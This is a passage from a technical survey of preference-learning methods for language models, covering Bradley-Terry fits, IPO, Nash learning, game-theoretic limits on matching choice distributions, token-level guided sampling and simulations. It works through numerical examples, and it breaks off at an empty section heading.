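Under the second distribution, 69% of comparisons between different responses are between A and B, so the fit gets that pair nearly right. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses the fit's dependence on which pairs are compared as an argument against reward models. A *preference model*, a network that takes both responses and predicts P(y ≻ y') directly, would learn the first row from either dataset. The paper acknowledges that with limited data, a preference model's accuracy still depends on which pairs people compared.

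Halpern and colleagues explain that ranking by w favours broadly acceptable responses over ones with strong supporters and strong opponents, and critics say this rewards blandness. Developers who keep only the majority vote for each pair instead rank responses by the number of opponents they beat. In the example, this rule puts A first even when opponents are drawn uniformly.

The theorem also requires that every score can vary independently, which isn't true of a neural network that computes all scores from shared parameters. Suppose a reward model scores each response by multiplying its length by a fitted number. Everyone ranks a 110-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 200-word answer last. The two comparisons with the 200-word answer outweigh the third, so the fitted number is negative and the 100-word answer scores higher than the 110-word one, even though everyone prefers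 the latter. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that such failures can occur for a wide class of training losses when scores are linear in fixed features.

### Near-duplicate opponents

Language models often write the same answer in several wordings, which changes the mix of opponents. Take the judge above with uniform opponents and add two more copies of B. C's share of the opponents falls from 1/3 to 1/5, and A now leads B by 0.58 to 0.56. B loses its lead because the data contain more copies of it. (If Bradley-Terry were exactly true, the copies would leave unpenalised score differences unchanged.)

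Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit with a penalty isn't robust to such changes, because adding a response arbitrarily similar to an existing one can change the learned scores substantially. They propose weighting each comparison by the product of the two responses' weights. They represent each response by an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the whole embedding space closer to it than to any other response in the data.

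In the paper's illustration, the space is a square and the responses are at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response reduces that response's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original 0.375, and the other weights barely change. The paper proves that the weighted fit is robust if people's preferences vary smoothly across the space.

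Procaccia and colleagues also test both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave the highest average score to romance, but after near-duplicates were added, it gave the highest to art. The weighted fit's averages stayed roughly the same. This is a constructed case with one prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is.

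The weighted fit ranks responses by average win probability too, but against opponents spread evenly through the embedding space. This is another choice of μ, though it can give a large weight to an outlandish response with no close neighbours, even if no model would normally write it. Halpern and colleagues also note that the guarantee depends on the chosen measure of similarity.

### Is win rate the only legitimate evaluation?

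Zhang and Ranganath argue that some form of win rate is the only evaluation of a model that preference data can justify. They consider any rule φ that scores a model π against opponents from μ, and they impose two conditions on the rule.

- **Preference-consistency.** If there is one prompt, the model always writes y and the opponent is always y', then φ = h(P(y ≻ y')) for some strictly increasing function h.
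- **Prevalence-consistency.** If the model is a mixture of two models, φ is the matching weighted average of their values. The same holds for mixtures of opponents and of prompts.

The conclusion follows almost at once. Any model is a mixture of models that always write the same response, so the second condition splits φ into single comparisons, and the first gives the value of each:

φ = E[ h(P(y ≻ y')) ], with y drawn from π and y' from μ

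and averaged over prompts. With h(t) = t, this is the ordinary win rate.

The argument depends mainly on the second condition, and there are good reasons to reject it. The condition implies that no mixture of responses can have a higher value than the best single response in it, so φ can't reward variety. This rules out by assumption Xiao and colleagues' goal of matching the choice distribution. It also rules out valuing a model by the chance that at least one of four samples is good, or by its performance against its worst opponent. Averaging suits a user who reads one response and cares about the typical result, but preference data don't show that this is the right use.

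The function h is also open, and the choice can change which of two models is better. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds and the opponent is always B, with strength 3. One model always writes B. Another writes a response of strength 1,000 30% of the time and C, with strength 1, the rest of the time. The second model's win rate is 0.3 × 0.997 + 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.47, so the first is better by win rate, at 0.5. But if h is the log-odds, φ is the model's average score minus B's, which is 0 for the first model and about 0.97 for the second, so the second is better.

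Munos and colleagues also observe that maximising scores can conflict with maximising the chance of winning, even when Bradley-Terry is true. This is compatible with Zhang and Ranganath's proof that under Bradley-Terry every h and every μ have the same optimum, because their proof allows a model to write the top response every time. A developer choosing between two imperfect models doesn't have that option.

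### Training on average win probability

*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the average win probability itself as the reward. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets it out, training maximises the chance of beating an opponent from μ, minus a KL penalty with coefficient τ. The optimum is the base model tilted by w:

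π(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(w(y)/τ)

In *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), the opponents come from the base model. With those opponents and τ = 0.1, the optimum in the running example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07.

Since w lies between 0 and 1, the tilt can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of exp(1/τ). Bradley-Terry scores have no such limit, so if A wins every recorded comparison with B, IPO has a finite target but DPO does not.

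IPO doesn't need an estimate of w, because its loss uses only the recorded winners and losers. Write g(y) = log(π(y)/π0(y)) for how much training has raised a response's log-probability. The loss is the average of

( g(y_w) − g(y_l) − 1/(2τ) )²

To see why this works, take two responses y and y' drawn independently from μ. The target for g(y) − g(y') is 1/(2τ) if y wins and −1/(2τ) if it loses, so its expected value is (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ. Least squares makes the average of g(y) − g(y') over opponents equal the average target for each y, which gives

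g(y) = w(y)/τ + constant

The Bradley-Terry fit turns w into scores through a nonlinear function, whereas IPO uses w in proportion. The argument requires both responses in each pair to come from μ, so a developer who trains on an existing dataset gets w against the opponents in that dataset.

As in standard preference training, the base model's probabilities can outweigh the judge's preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model with zero IPO loss on a pair can still give the preferred response the lower probability. With τ = 0.1, zero loss means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the other by e⁵, or about 148. If the base model wrote the other response 1,000 times as often as the preferred one, the trained model still writes it almost 7 times as often.

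### Opponents that adapt

IPO fixes the opponents in advance. *Nash learning from human feedback*, proposed by Munos and colleagues, looks for a model that does well against every opponent. Let P(π ≻ π') be the probability that the judge prefers a draw from π to a draw from π'. The objective is

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

This is a game between two models whose payoffs sum to 1. A solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. A player using an equilibrium strategy wins at least half the time against any opponent. Halpern and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long studied the same solution under the name *maximal lottery*.

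For the judge who prefers A to each of B and C with probability 0.6, the solution is always to write A, so the answer no longer depends on μ. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, for preferences without ties, the solution uses more than one response exactly when no response beats all the others. In that case, it uses at least three.

The probabilities in such a mixture are hard to interpret as preferences. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.9, and C beats A with probability 0.7. The equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to how far the winner's probability exceeds 0.5 when the other two are compared. These margins are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, which normalise to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. A is twice as likely as B, although B has the highest average win probability against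 uniform opponents. If B's margin over C grew, A would become more likely.

Mixing makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people in nearly equal numbers. Each type has one firm preference, and the three preferences form a cycle. A model trained only to maximise Bradley-Terry scores always gives one response, and a tiny change in the proportions switches it to another. The equilibrium keeps the probability of each response close to 1/3.

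Average utility gives another argument for Nash learning. Suppose each annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and their Bradley-Terry scores are those utilities multiplied by η. Pairwise probabilities can't show how strongly each person feels. For example, let η = 10 and suppose a quarter of the annotators value A at 1 and B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.07. B wins just over half the comparisons, but A's average utility is nearly five times as high. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, with one comparison per annotator and large η, every method's worst case falls short of the best average utility by a factor of at least about η/2. Nash learning achieves that bound, while choosing the response with the highest fitted Bradley-Terry score falls short by a factor of at least about η in its worst case.

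In practice, developers add a KL penalty for both players. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a *quantal response equilibrium*, a standard concept for players who choose better options more often but not always. It satisfies IPO's formula with the trained model as its own opponent distribution:

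π(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

where P(y ≻ π) is the average win probability of y against draws from π. In the running example with τ = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.58, 0.34 and 0.08, compared with IPO's 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. A gains because its advantage over B is larger against strong opponents: A is 0.17 more likely than B to beat A or B, but only 0.11 more likely to beat C.

Munos and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the equilibrium. At each step, it draws opponents from a blend of the current model and the base model, then raises the probability of responses that beat them. With exact updates, the KL divergence from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

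### Can a game reproduce the choice distribution?

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask what happens if the payoff is some function Ψ of the win probability. They study games without a KL penalty and assume that no two responses tie. One desirable property is *Smith consistency*. The *Smith set* is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it, and a Smith-consistent method uses only responses from that group. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, this holds exactly when

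Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2

The win probability and its log-odds both qualify. The first condition can fail in practice because some preference models give the two orders of a pair probabilities that don't sum to 1.

Smith consistency conflicts with preference matching. If Bradley-Terry holds and no scores are equal, the highest-scoring response beats all the others, so it is the only member of the Smith set. In the running example, every Smith-consistent game ends with a model that always writes A, whereas the choice distribution gives A a probability of only 0.6.

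The problem remains even without Smith consistency. Shi and colleagues let p be the target distribution and consider games in which a response y earns a fixed payoff C against itself and f(p(y)/p(y')) against another response y', where f is smooth and neither f nor C depends on p or on the number of responses. They prove that no choice of f and C makes p the game's only solution for every p. Under Bradley-Terry, p(y)/p(y') is the odds that y beats y', so the result covers every payoff that is a smooth function of the win probability.

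The proof uses the fact that if p is the only solution, it must earn the same payoff against every opposing response. Shifting a little probability between two responses must preserve this equality, which forces f to have the form

f(u) = k · log u + c + d/u

Putting this back into the equality gives k = 0 and C = c − d(n − 1). If C, c and d can't depend on n, then d = 0 and all payoffs are equal, so every distribution is a solution.

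If the payoffs may depend on n, the number of possible responses, matching is possible. In the example, a response can earn n − 1 = 2 against itself and the negative of its odds of losing against any other response. The choice distribution then earns exactly 0 against each of A, B and C. But this requires knowing n, which for text is extremely large or infinite.

The theorem restricts only the payoffs, so a penalty or bonus can still be added to each player's objective. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds payoff is r(y) − r(y'), so each player's best strategy doesn't depend on the other's. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, each player has the objective that Xiao and colleagues use, and the solution is the choice distribution. For text, this approach again has the problem of summing exp(r) over all possible strings.

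## Generating one token at a time from a probability for whole responses

The probabilities of complete responses don't directly give a language model the probability of each first token. For example, the distribution of responses that beat reference C gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.140, 0.368 and 0.491. If A and C begin with the token "Yes" and B begins with "No", the model has to choose between "Yes" and "No" before there is a complete response to score.

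The correct probability of "Yes" is the total probability of all responses that begin with it, which is 0.632 here. For real text, this sum has too many terms to compute, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues point out in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024).

### The exact rule

The sum can be rewritten as an average, which a developer can estimate by sampling. Call an unfinished response u a *prefix*, and let V(u) be the chance that the response ends up good if the base model finishes it:

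V(u) = E[ p(G = 1 | x, y) ], with y drawn from the base model's responses that begin with u

Adding up π0(y | x) · p(G = 1 | x, y) over all responses that begin with u gives π0(u) · V(u), where π0(u) is the base model's probability of writing u. This is the prefix's share before normalisation. Dividing the share of u followed by a token v by the share of u gives the probability of v:

p(v | u, G = 1) = π0(v | u) · V(uv) / V(u)

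The model therefore multiplies each next-token probability by V, the chance of a good ending after that token, and renormalises. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) states this rule for any non-negative weighting of complete responses. Multiplying the resulting probabilities across a whole response cancels every V except the first and last, which leaves the Bayes formula for p(y | x, G = 1).

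In the example, the base model writes "Yes" with probability 0.7, then continues to A with probability 1/7 and to C with probability 6/7. The chance of a good ending is 1/7 × 6/7 + 6/7 × 1/2 ≈ 0.551 after "Yes" and 0.750 after "No".

| First token | Base model | Chance of a good ending | Product | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | 0.551 | 0.386 | 0.632 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.750 | 0.225 | 0.368 |

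After "Yes", the same rule gives A probability 2/9 and C probability 7/9, so the complete responses have their correct shares of 0.140 and 0.491.

"Yes" begins the judge's favourite response, but it has the lower chance of a good ending because the base model usually continues from it to C. V(u) measures the chance of a good ending, not the quality of the text so far. If the base model continued to A half the time, V("Yes") would rise to 0.679 even if the judge's preferences stayed the same.

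The same forecast appears in reinforcement learning, where the *advantage* of a token measures how much better it is than the model's average choice. *TPPO* (2026) shows that when the only reward is final success or failure, a token's advantage is how much it changes the probability of success. Here "Yes" lowers that probability from 0.611 to 0.551, and "No" raises it to 0.750.

### Prefix values for the tilted distribution

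For the tilted distribution, exp(r/β) takes the place of p(G = 1 | x, y), and the derivation is otherwise the same. Define

Q(u) = β log E[ exp(r(x,y)/β) ], with y drawn as before

Then q(v | u) is proportional to π0(v | u) · exp(Q(uv)/β). *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) proves this token by token. With β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 1.71 after "Yes" and 3 after "No", so "Yes" has a probability of 0.571.

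Some methods guide the model by the plain average of the score over continuations rather than by Q(u). *Q♯* (2025) shows that this doesn't generally solve the KL-penalised problem. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead gives a prefix the score of its best completion, which suits a search for the highest score. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) proves that Q(u) lies between the average and the maximum. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks to zero.

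### Scoring an unfinished response

A reward model outputs a number for any text, including a prefix, but that number isn't necessarily useful for guiding generation. Rashid and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry scorer trained only on complete responses can give prefixes any values, because prefix scores don't appear in its loss. A scorer could return zero until the last token and still score complete responses perfectly. A model guided by this scorer would choose every token except the last exactly as the base model does.

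To fix this, Rashid and colleagues also train on prefixes, giving each prefix the label of the response it came from. The score difference between two prefixes gives the probability that a response beginning with one beat a response beginning with the other in the data. With pairs drawn from the base model, a "Yes" response beats a "No" response 31% of the time, which gives odds of 0.45, but the tilted distribution requires a ratio of 1.71/3, or 0.57. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't reproduce a single tilted distribution.

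It still improved on using a complete-response scorer directly. On summaries of Reddit posts, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 2.36. But on a broader set of instructions, its average reward was only 0.21, compared with 1.15 for picking the best of ten ordinary responses.

*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) writes the score as a sum of next-token log-probabilities from a second language model, which is trained on comparisons of complete responses. At each step, the sampler multiplies the two models' next-token probabilities (the second raised to the power 1/β) and renormalises. The paper proves that such sums can represent any Bradley-Terry scores for a finite set of responses. The sampling rule is still inexact, because renormalising at each token doesn't account for how much the two models' probabilities will overlap on later tokens. In the running example, the second model would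 learn the choice distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the combined sampler would generate B much too rarely.

All the rows below use β = 1 and exact scores for complete responses. They differ only in how they treat the first token.

| Guidance for the first token | Probability of "Yes" | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(u), the exact value | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| Average score | 0.501 | 0.251 | 0.499 | 0.251 |
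| Best completion | 0.824 | 0.412 | 0.176 | 0.412 |
| Zero until the last token | 0.700 | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.350 |
| Training on prefixes | 0.511 | 0.256 | 0.489 | 0.256 |
| Product of two models | 0.845 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 |

Yuan and colleagues identify one kind of score that does give correct prefix values without any training on prefixes. It is DPO's score, β log(π(y)/π0(y)), where π is the trained model. Averaging π(y)/π0(y) over the base model's continuations of u replaces the base model's probabilities with those of π, which sum to 1. What remains is π(u)/π0(u), so

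β log( π(u)/π0(u) ) = β log E[ exp(r(x,y)/β) ] = Q(u)

The score of a prefix is therefore the same log-ratio, computed on the tokens so far. This holds regardless of how well π was trained, but Q is then the value for the scores that π represents, which may differ from the judge's scores.

### Sampling complete responses

Rejection sampling can sample the target exactly without evaluating prefixes. It needs only a weight for each complete response and an upper limit on that weight. For the tilted distribution, a developer who knows that no score r exceeds M can accept each draw from the base model with probability exp((r − M)/β). In the example with β = 1, the developer accepts A always, B half the time and C one time in six, or about one draw in three overall.

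Rejection sampling can take an enormous number of draws when responses are long. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a base model writes the letters a, b and c equally often, and a response is good if it contains no c. At 100 letters, rejection sampling needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ draws per accepted response. Accepting or rejecting each letter separately takes about 150 tries in total, but requires exact prefix values.

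Protein designers have the same problem when few generated sequences have the property they want. In *ProteinGuide*, Xiong, Gaur and colleagues (2026) apply Bayes' rule at each sampling step instead of filtering finished sequences. In one experiment, they used a fast approximation to the rule, with measurements from one library of 2,000 variants, to design gene editors. A single round produced editors that were more efficient than those from seven earlier rounds of directed evolution.

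A developer who can draw only a fixed number N of responses from the base model can pick one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This method, *soft best-of-N*, needs only scores for complete responses, but for finite N it only approximates the tilted distribution. With β = 1 and N = 2, it is the same as letting the Bradley-Terry judge pick from two draws. With N = 4, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.204, 0.420 and 0.376, still noticeably different from the tilted distribution.

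*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the method's output distribution and the tilted distribution falls in proportion to 1/N, and that this rate can't be improved in general. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) bounds how far the method moves from the base model, using the distribution of the base model's scores, whereas an earlier bound used only their range. Neither result helps if good responses are so rare that none of the N draws is good.

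### Learned values and classifiers

Sampling token by token with the exact rule requires V or Q for every prefix. Developers usually train a network, called a *value function*, on continuations sampled from the base model to predict the final outcome from a prefix. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) found that such networks become much more accurate if they are also given other responses to the same prompt and their rewards.

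Token-level sampling is exact if the values are exact, but small errors in the values can accumulate. If the value function in the three-letter example overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, the sampler writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Every response is still good, but the total variation distance from the target, meaning the largest error in the probability of any set of responses, is about 0.06 at 10 letters and 0.55 at 1,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors don't accumulate like this if the values are exact for some other target, as the log-ratios of Yuan and colleagues are.

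A *token-level preference classifier* estimates the probability of a label, such as "good" or "concise", from a prefix and a candidate next token. Sampling with it is exact if it returns V(uv) for the base model's own continuations. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of this kind in *CLIPer* for six styles, including concise, playful and harsh. It scores every possible next token in one pass, and the sampler multiplies each token's probability under the base model by the classifier's probability raised to a power α.

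This method departs from the exact rule in two ways. First, the training texts were the top-scoring responses to prompts that asked for each style, so the classifier learns which of the six collections a prefix resembles rather than how the base model would finish it. Second, the method uses α = 0.8, a value chosen by tuning, and applying a power at each token gives different probabilities from applying it to the complete response. For example, with α = 2 and C as the reference, the token-level rule gives "Yes" a probability of 0.557, while squaring the complete-response probabilities gives 0.570.

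The guided model's responses won 83% of comparisons with the base model's ordinary responses, but only 53% when the prompt asked the base model for the style. The classifier takes little compute and clearly changes the style, but these win rates don't measure whether the samples follow the intended distribution.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues correct for errors in the estimated value V̂ by letting the sampler delete tokens. From a prefix u, the sampler adds token v with weight π0(v | u) · V̂(uv) or deletes the last token with weight V̂(u). Half the time it leaves the prefix unchanged, for technical reasons.

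Multiplying all the weights at u by π0(u) shows why this works. The weight for moving from u to uv becomes π0(uv) · V̂(uv), which is also the weight for moving back. In the long run, the sampler therefore visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete response y has only one connection, to the prefix one token shorter, so its weight is π0(y) · V̂(y). If the values of complete responses are exact, the complete responses it generates follow the target exactly, even if the values of incomplete responses are wrong.

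Large errors make the sampler slower. With moderate errors, the number of steps needed to obtain a complete response grows roughly as the cube of its length. According to the paper, a simple change can reduce this to the square.

In one experiment, a small language model wrote test cases for Python functions. The error in the distribution of test lengths was 92 with token-level sampling and 70 with backtracking. Backtracking did no better on the mix of data types. To save time, the program stopped at the first complete response, so the exactness proof doesn't cover these results.

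### Particle methods

A *particle method*, or sequential Monte Carlo, extends N prefixes in parallel. After each token, it weights each prefix by V̂(uv)/V̂(u), then draws N prefixes in proportion to these weights, copying promising ones and dropping others. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) explains that this gives an unbiased estimate of the normalising constant for any positive prefix values, provided that the final weights are exact. The samples are only approximate. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) notes that copying makes the samples less diverse but usually more representative of the target.

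Even perfect values don't make the method exact. With a single particle there is nothing to choose between, so it just returns a response from the base model. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most

H · √( C · (1 + D) / N )

where H is the number of tokens, C is the largest factor by which the target raises any next-token probability, and D measures the error in the values. With H = 100, C = 2 and perfect values, getting this bound down to 0.1 takes two million particles. The bound may be pessimistic, but they also prove that the number needed can grow at least as fast as √H, even with perfect values. Replacing the copying step with token-level rejection removes this problem.

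Golowich and colleagues tested the theory by using one prompt for the base distribution and another for the target, so they could compute the exact values. As predicted, sampling error was larger when the two distributions differed more or the values were less accurate. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, they ran 32 particles and returned the highest-scoring one. For the vast majority of problems, this was at least as accurate as best-of-32.

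But value functions that fitted the target less well often led to more correct answers, even when the researchers picked a final particle at random. They suspect that sharper values remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some correct ones. A user who needs one correct answer may not mind, but the samples no longer represent the full range of good responses.

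## Simulations in which the true distribution is known

With real preference data, nobody knows which distribution the judge had in mind, or whether there was one. In a simulation, the experimenter picks a distribution, writes a program that turns it into choices between pairs, trains a model on those choices alone, and compares the result with the original distribution.

### One annotator who follows the assumed rule

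Dumoulin and colleagues began with a distribution over numbers from −10 to 10 instead of texts. It combines two bell curves, one centred at −2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 and 40% of the probability, and one centred at 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 60%. A simulated annotator who followed Luce's rule compared 32,768 uniformly random pairs of numbers, and a small neural network learned a score from the results. After normalisation, the exponential of this score closely matched both peaks. The paper shows the match as two overlapping curves, without a measure of the error.

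The annotator's choices depend on the height of the curve at each number, not on how much probability lies under the whole peak. The curve is about 2.7 times as high at −2.5 as at 2.5, so the annotator prefers −2.5 in 73% of comparisons between the two, even though the other peak holds more probability. The data were also plentiful for such a simple problem, with about 3,200 comparisons that included a number within two standard deviations of the narrow peak.

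The same annotator was also used to test DPO. The base model was a broad bell curve around zero. In theory, DPO ends at the product of the base model and the annotator's distribution raised to the power 1/β. Raising a bell curve to that power multiplies its standard deviation by √β, so with β = 16 the annotator's narrow peak becomes four times as wide before the multiplication. The trained models followed the predicted curves for β = 1, 4 and 16. When the annotator instead used DPO's own rule and judged each number by its improvement on the base model, DPO recovered the annotator's distribution.

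*Beyond RLHF* tests standard preference training on a toy problem with vocabulary and context sizes of 10 and randomly generated ideal and base models. For each number of comparisons, the researchers tried a wide range of β and kept the best result. The error of standard training still levelled off above zero as the data grew, while the version with an entropy bonus kept approaching the ideal model. The simulated annotator followed the power rule that the entropy version assumes, so the test's design favoured that version.

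Mikkola and colleagues tested their correction of the winners' distribution on known densities. For one of these, a thin ring in the plane, they used 2,000 comparisons of uniformly drawn points. Winners often fall inside the ring, where the target density is almost zero, because points there still beat points further from the ring. An earlier method, which raises the winners' density to the same power everywhere, put too many samples there. The new correction, which varies from place to place, removed most of them. The Wasserstein distance to the target, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, was 0.87 with the earlier method and 0.39 with the new correction.

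Exact recovery requires knowing how noisy the annotator's choices are, so Mikkola and colleagues also tried wrong noise levels. These worsened the results only to a limited extent in their low-dimensional problems. When the true noise was more than six times the assumed level, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.60 for a crescent-shaped target, but only from 0.39 to 0.45 for the ring.

### Two coffee drinkers

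Dumoulin and colleagues then split the two-peaked distribution between two annotators who rate coffee by temperature. One likes it iced, around −2.5, and answers 40% of the questions, while the other likes it hot, around 2.5, and answers the remaining 60%. Both follow Luce's rule, and the data don't show which annotator gave each answer.

The two peaks and their weights are the same as before, but the comparisons are very different. In the table, −2.5 is iced, 0 is lukewarm and 2.5 is hot.

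| Comparison | One annotator who likes both | Two annotators, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Iced over lukewarm | 98% | 40% |
| Hot over lukewarm | 96% | 57% |
| Iced over hot | 73% | 40% |

A model trained as if there were a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys. Lukewarm coffee does well because the iced-coffee drinker prefers it to hot coffee, the hot-coffee drinker prefers it to iced coffee, and both prefer it to any temperature below −5 or above 5. When each temperature is compared with others spread evenly over the range, the iced-coffee drinker's favourite wins about 69% of pooled comparisons, the hot-coffee drinker's favourite wins 75%, and a temperature of 1.25 wins 78%. Bradley-Terry training ranks temperatures by this average win rate, so it gives the highest score to a temperature between the two favourites.

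Dumoulin and colleagues fixed the problem by training two copies of the model together, one for each annotator, with a little random noise so that they started out different. This recovered both annotators' distributions without a record of which annotator gave each answer. The fix relies on knowing that there are two annotators and that each follows Luce's rule. It didn't work in their larger experiment with sentences.

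### Short and long sentences

For that experiment, Dumoulin and colleagues trained three small language models on news sentences. They trained one on sentences of up to 20 tokens, another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and the third on sentences of any length below 50 tokens. Each model then served as a simulated annotator, with its own distribution as the true distribution.

| Annotator's own distribution | Prefers short to long, Luce's rule | Prefers short to long, probability per token |
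|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 100% | 100% |
| All lengths | 99% | 36% |
| Long sentences | 97% | 5% |

Under Luce's rule, the annotator whose own distribution consists of long sentences prefers a short sentence 97% of the time. If the annotator instead compares the average probability per token, this falls to 5%. The distribution is the same in both columns, so the difference comes only from the choice rule.

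Pooling comparisons from different annotators also distorts the trained model here. Dumoulin and colleagues collected 32,768 comparisons from an even mix of the short-sentence and long-sentence annotators, using the per-token rule for both the annotators and the model in training. The trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator would. When the comparisons came from a single annotator whose distribution was half short and half long sentences, the trained model correctly produced short and long sentences and few of medium length.

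A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10²²⁴ sentences of 50 tokens, so 32,768 comparisons cover almost none of them. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that the base model may already be restricted to plausible sentences, or that training can move a model in the right direction without recovering the whole distribution. They compare only sentence lengths, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

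### A simulated robot push

Comparisons can also concern what is likely to happen instead of what people like. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, studied a language model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. (The lead author is not the Shi of the game-theory paper discussed earlier.) In a physics simulation, a robot arm pushes a small cube towards a goal, past an object it should not touch. The model reads a description of the layout and the push, then assigns probabilities to 12 outcomes. Each outcome specifies where the cube ends up (at the target, elsewhere on the table or off it), whether anything touched the protected object, and whether the cube dropped. The nine outcomes with a contact or a drop count as hazards.

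The outcome depends on three things the description leaves out. Friction has four possible levels, the robot's controls have four possible delays, and a measured gap has five possible errors, which makes 80 equally likely combinations. Shi and colleagues simulated all 80 for every *condition*, meaning a layout with a particular push, so the true probability of an outcome is the fraction of the 80 runs that end in it.

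They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, directly on these true probabilities. On new layouts, its estimate of the total hazard probability was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. The model failed on layouts that varied the distance to the table's edge, so the later experiments exclude those layouts. They then trained the model further on comparisons, using conditions that it already predicted well.

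For each comparison, the program drew a real outcome from the true distribution and two candidate outcomes from another distribution, 80% of which was the model's own starting prediction and 20% uniform. The judge chose the candidate nearer to what had really happened. A difference in final region or in whether the cube dropped added one to the distance, and a difference in contact added two. Bradley-Terry training then used the model's probabilities as strengths, minimising

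−log [ p(winner) / (p(winner) + p(loser)) ]

and ignoring ties. This is DPO's loss with β = 1 and a uniform reference model.

### How outcomes that never happen gain probability

A smaller example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a cube can end up on the left, in the middle or on the right, with true probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4. A judge comparing two answers picks the one nearer to where the cube went, so if the cube went right, the judge prefers "middle" to "left". "Middle" therefore beats "left" 40% of the time and "right" 60%, although the cube never ends up in the middle. "Left" beats "right" 60% of the time.

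No Bradley-Terry strengths fit these three results exactly. If the candidates are uniform, the closest fit assigns probabilities of 0.427 to the left, 0.325 to the middle and 0.248 to the right. The middle outcome never happens but gets almost a third of the probability, for the same reason that lukewarm coffee did well. Each real outcome acts like an annotator with a different favourite, and the middle is every annotator's second choice.

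The general calculation needs only the true distribution, the candidate distribution r and the judge's rule. Let W(i,j) be the probability that the real outcome is nearer to i than to j. The condition for the optimum is the earlier one for a Bradley-Terry fit, adjusted for ties. For each outcome i,

Σ r(j) · [ W(i,j) − (W(i,j) + W(j,i)) · b(i)/(b(i) + b(j)) ] = 0, summing over all outcomes j

The first term inside the brackets is the actual frequency with which i beats j, and the second is the frequency the fitted model predicts. The solution b that sums to 1 is the distribution that training approaches. The language model enters the equations only through its starting prediction in r, so Shi and colleagues could calculate b for every condition before training began.

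A different loss, the *judge-aware loss*, recovers the true distribution from the same comparisons. For each recorded label, it adds up the model's probabilities for all the real outcomes that would have led the judge to give that label, and takes minus the logarithm of the sum. In the small example, "left" beats "middle" only if the cube went left, so this win rate gives p(left) = 0.6. "Right" beats "middle" only if the cube went right, which gives p(right) = 0.4 and therefore p(middle) = 0. The true distribution minimises the average loss because it correctly predicts how often the judge gives each label. A developer can use this loss only if the judge's rule is known.

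Bradley-Terry training would also succeed with a stricter judge that names a winner only when one candidate exactly matches what happened, and otherwise declares a tie. Then i beats j with probability p(i), and j beats i with probability p(j). Once training drops the ties, the remaining comparisons follow Luce's rule, and the fit returns 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The judge is truthful in both cases, so truthful comparisons aren't enough for Bradley-Terry training to recover the true distribution.

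### What training did to the accurate model

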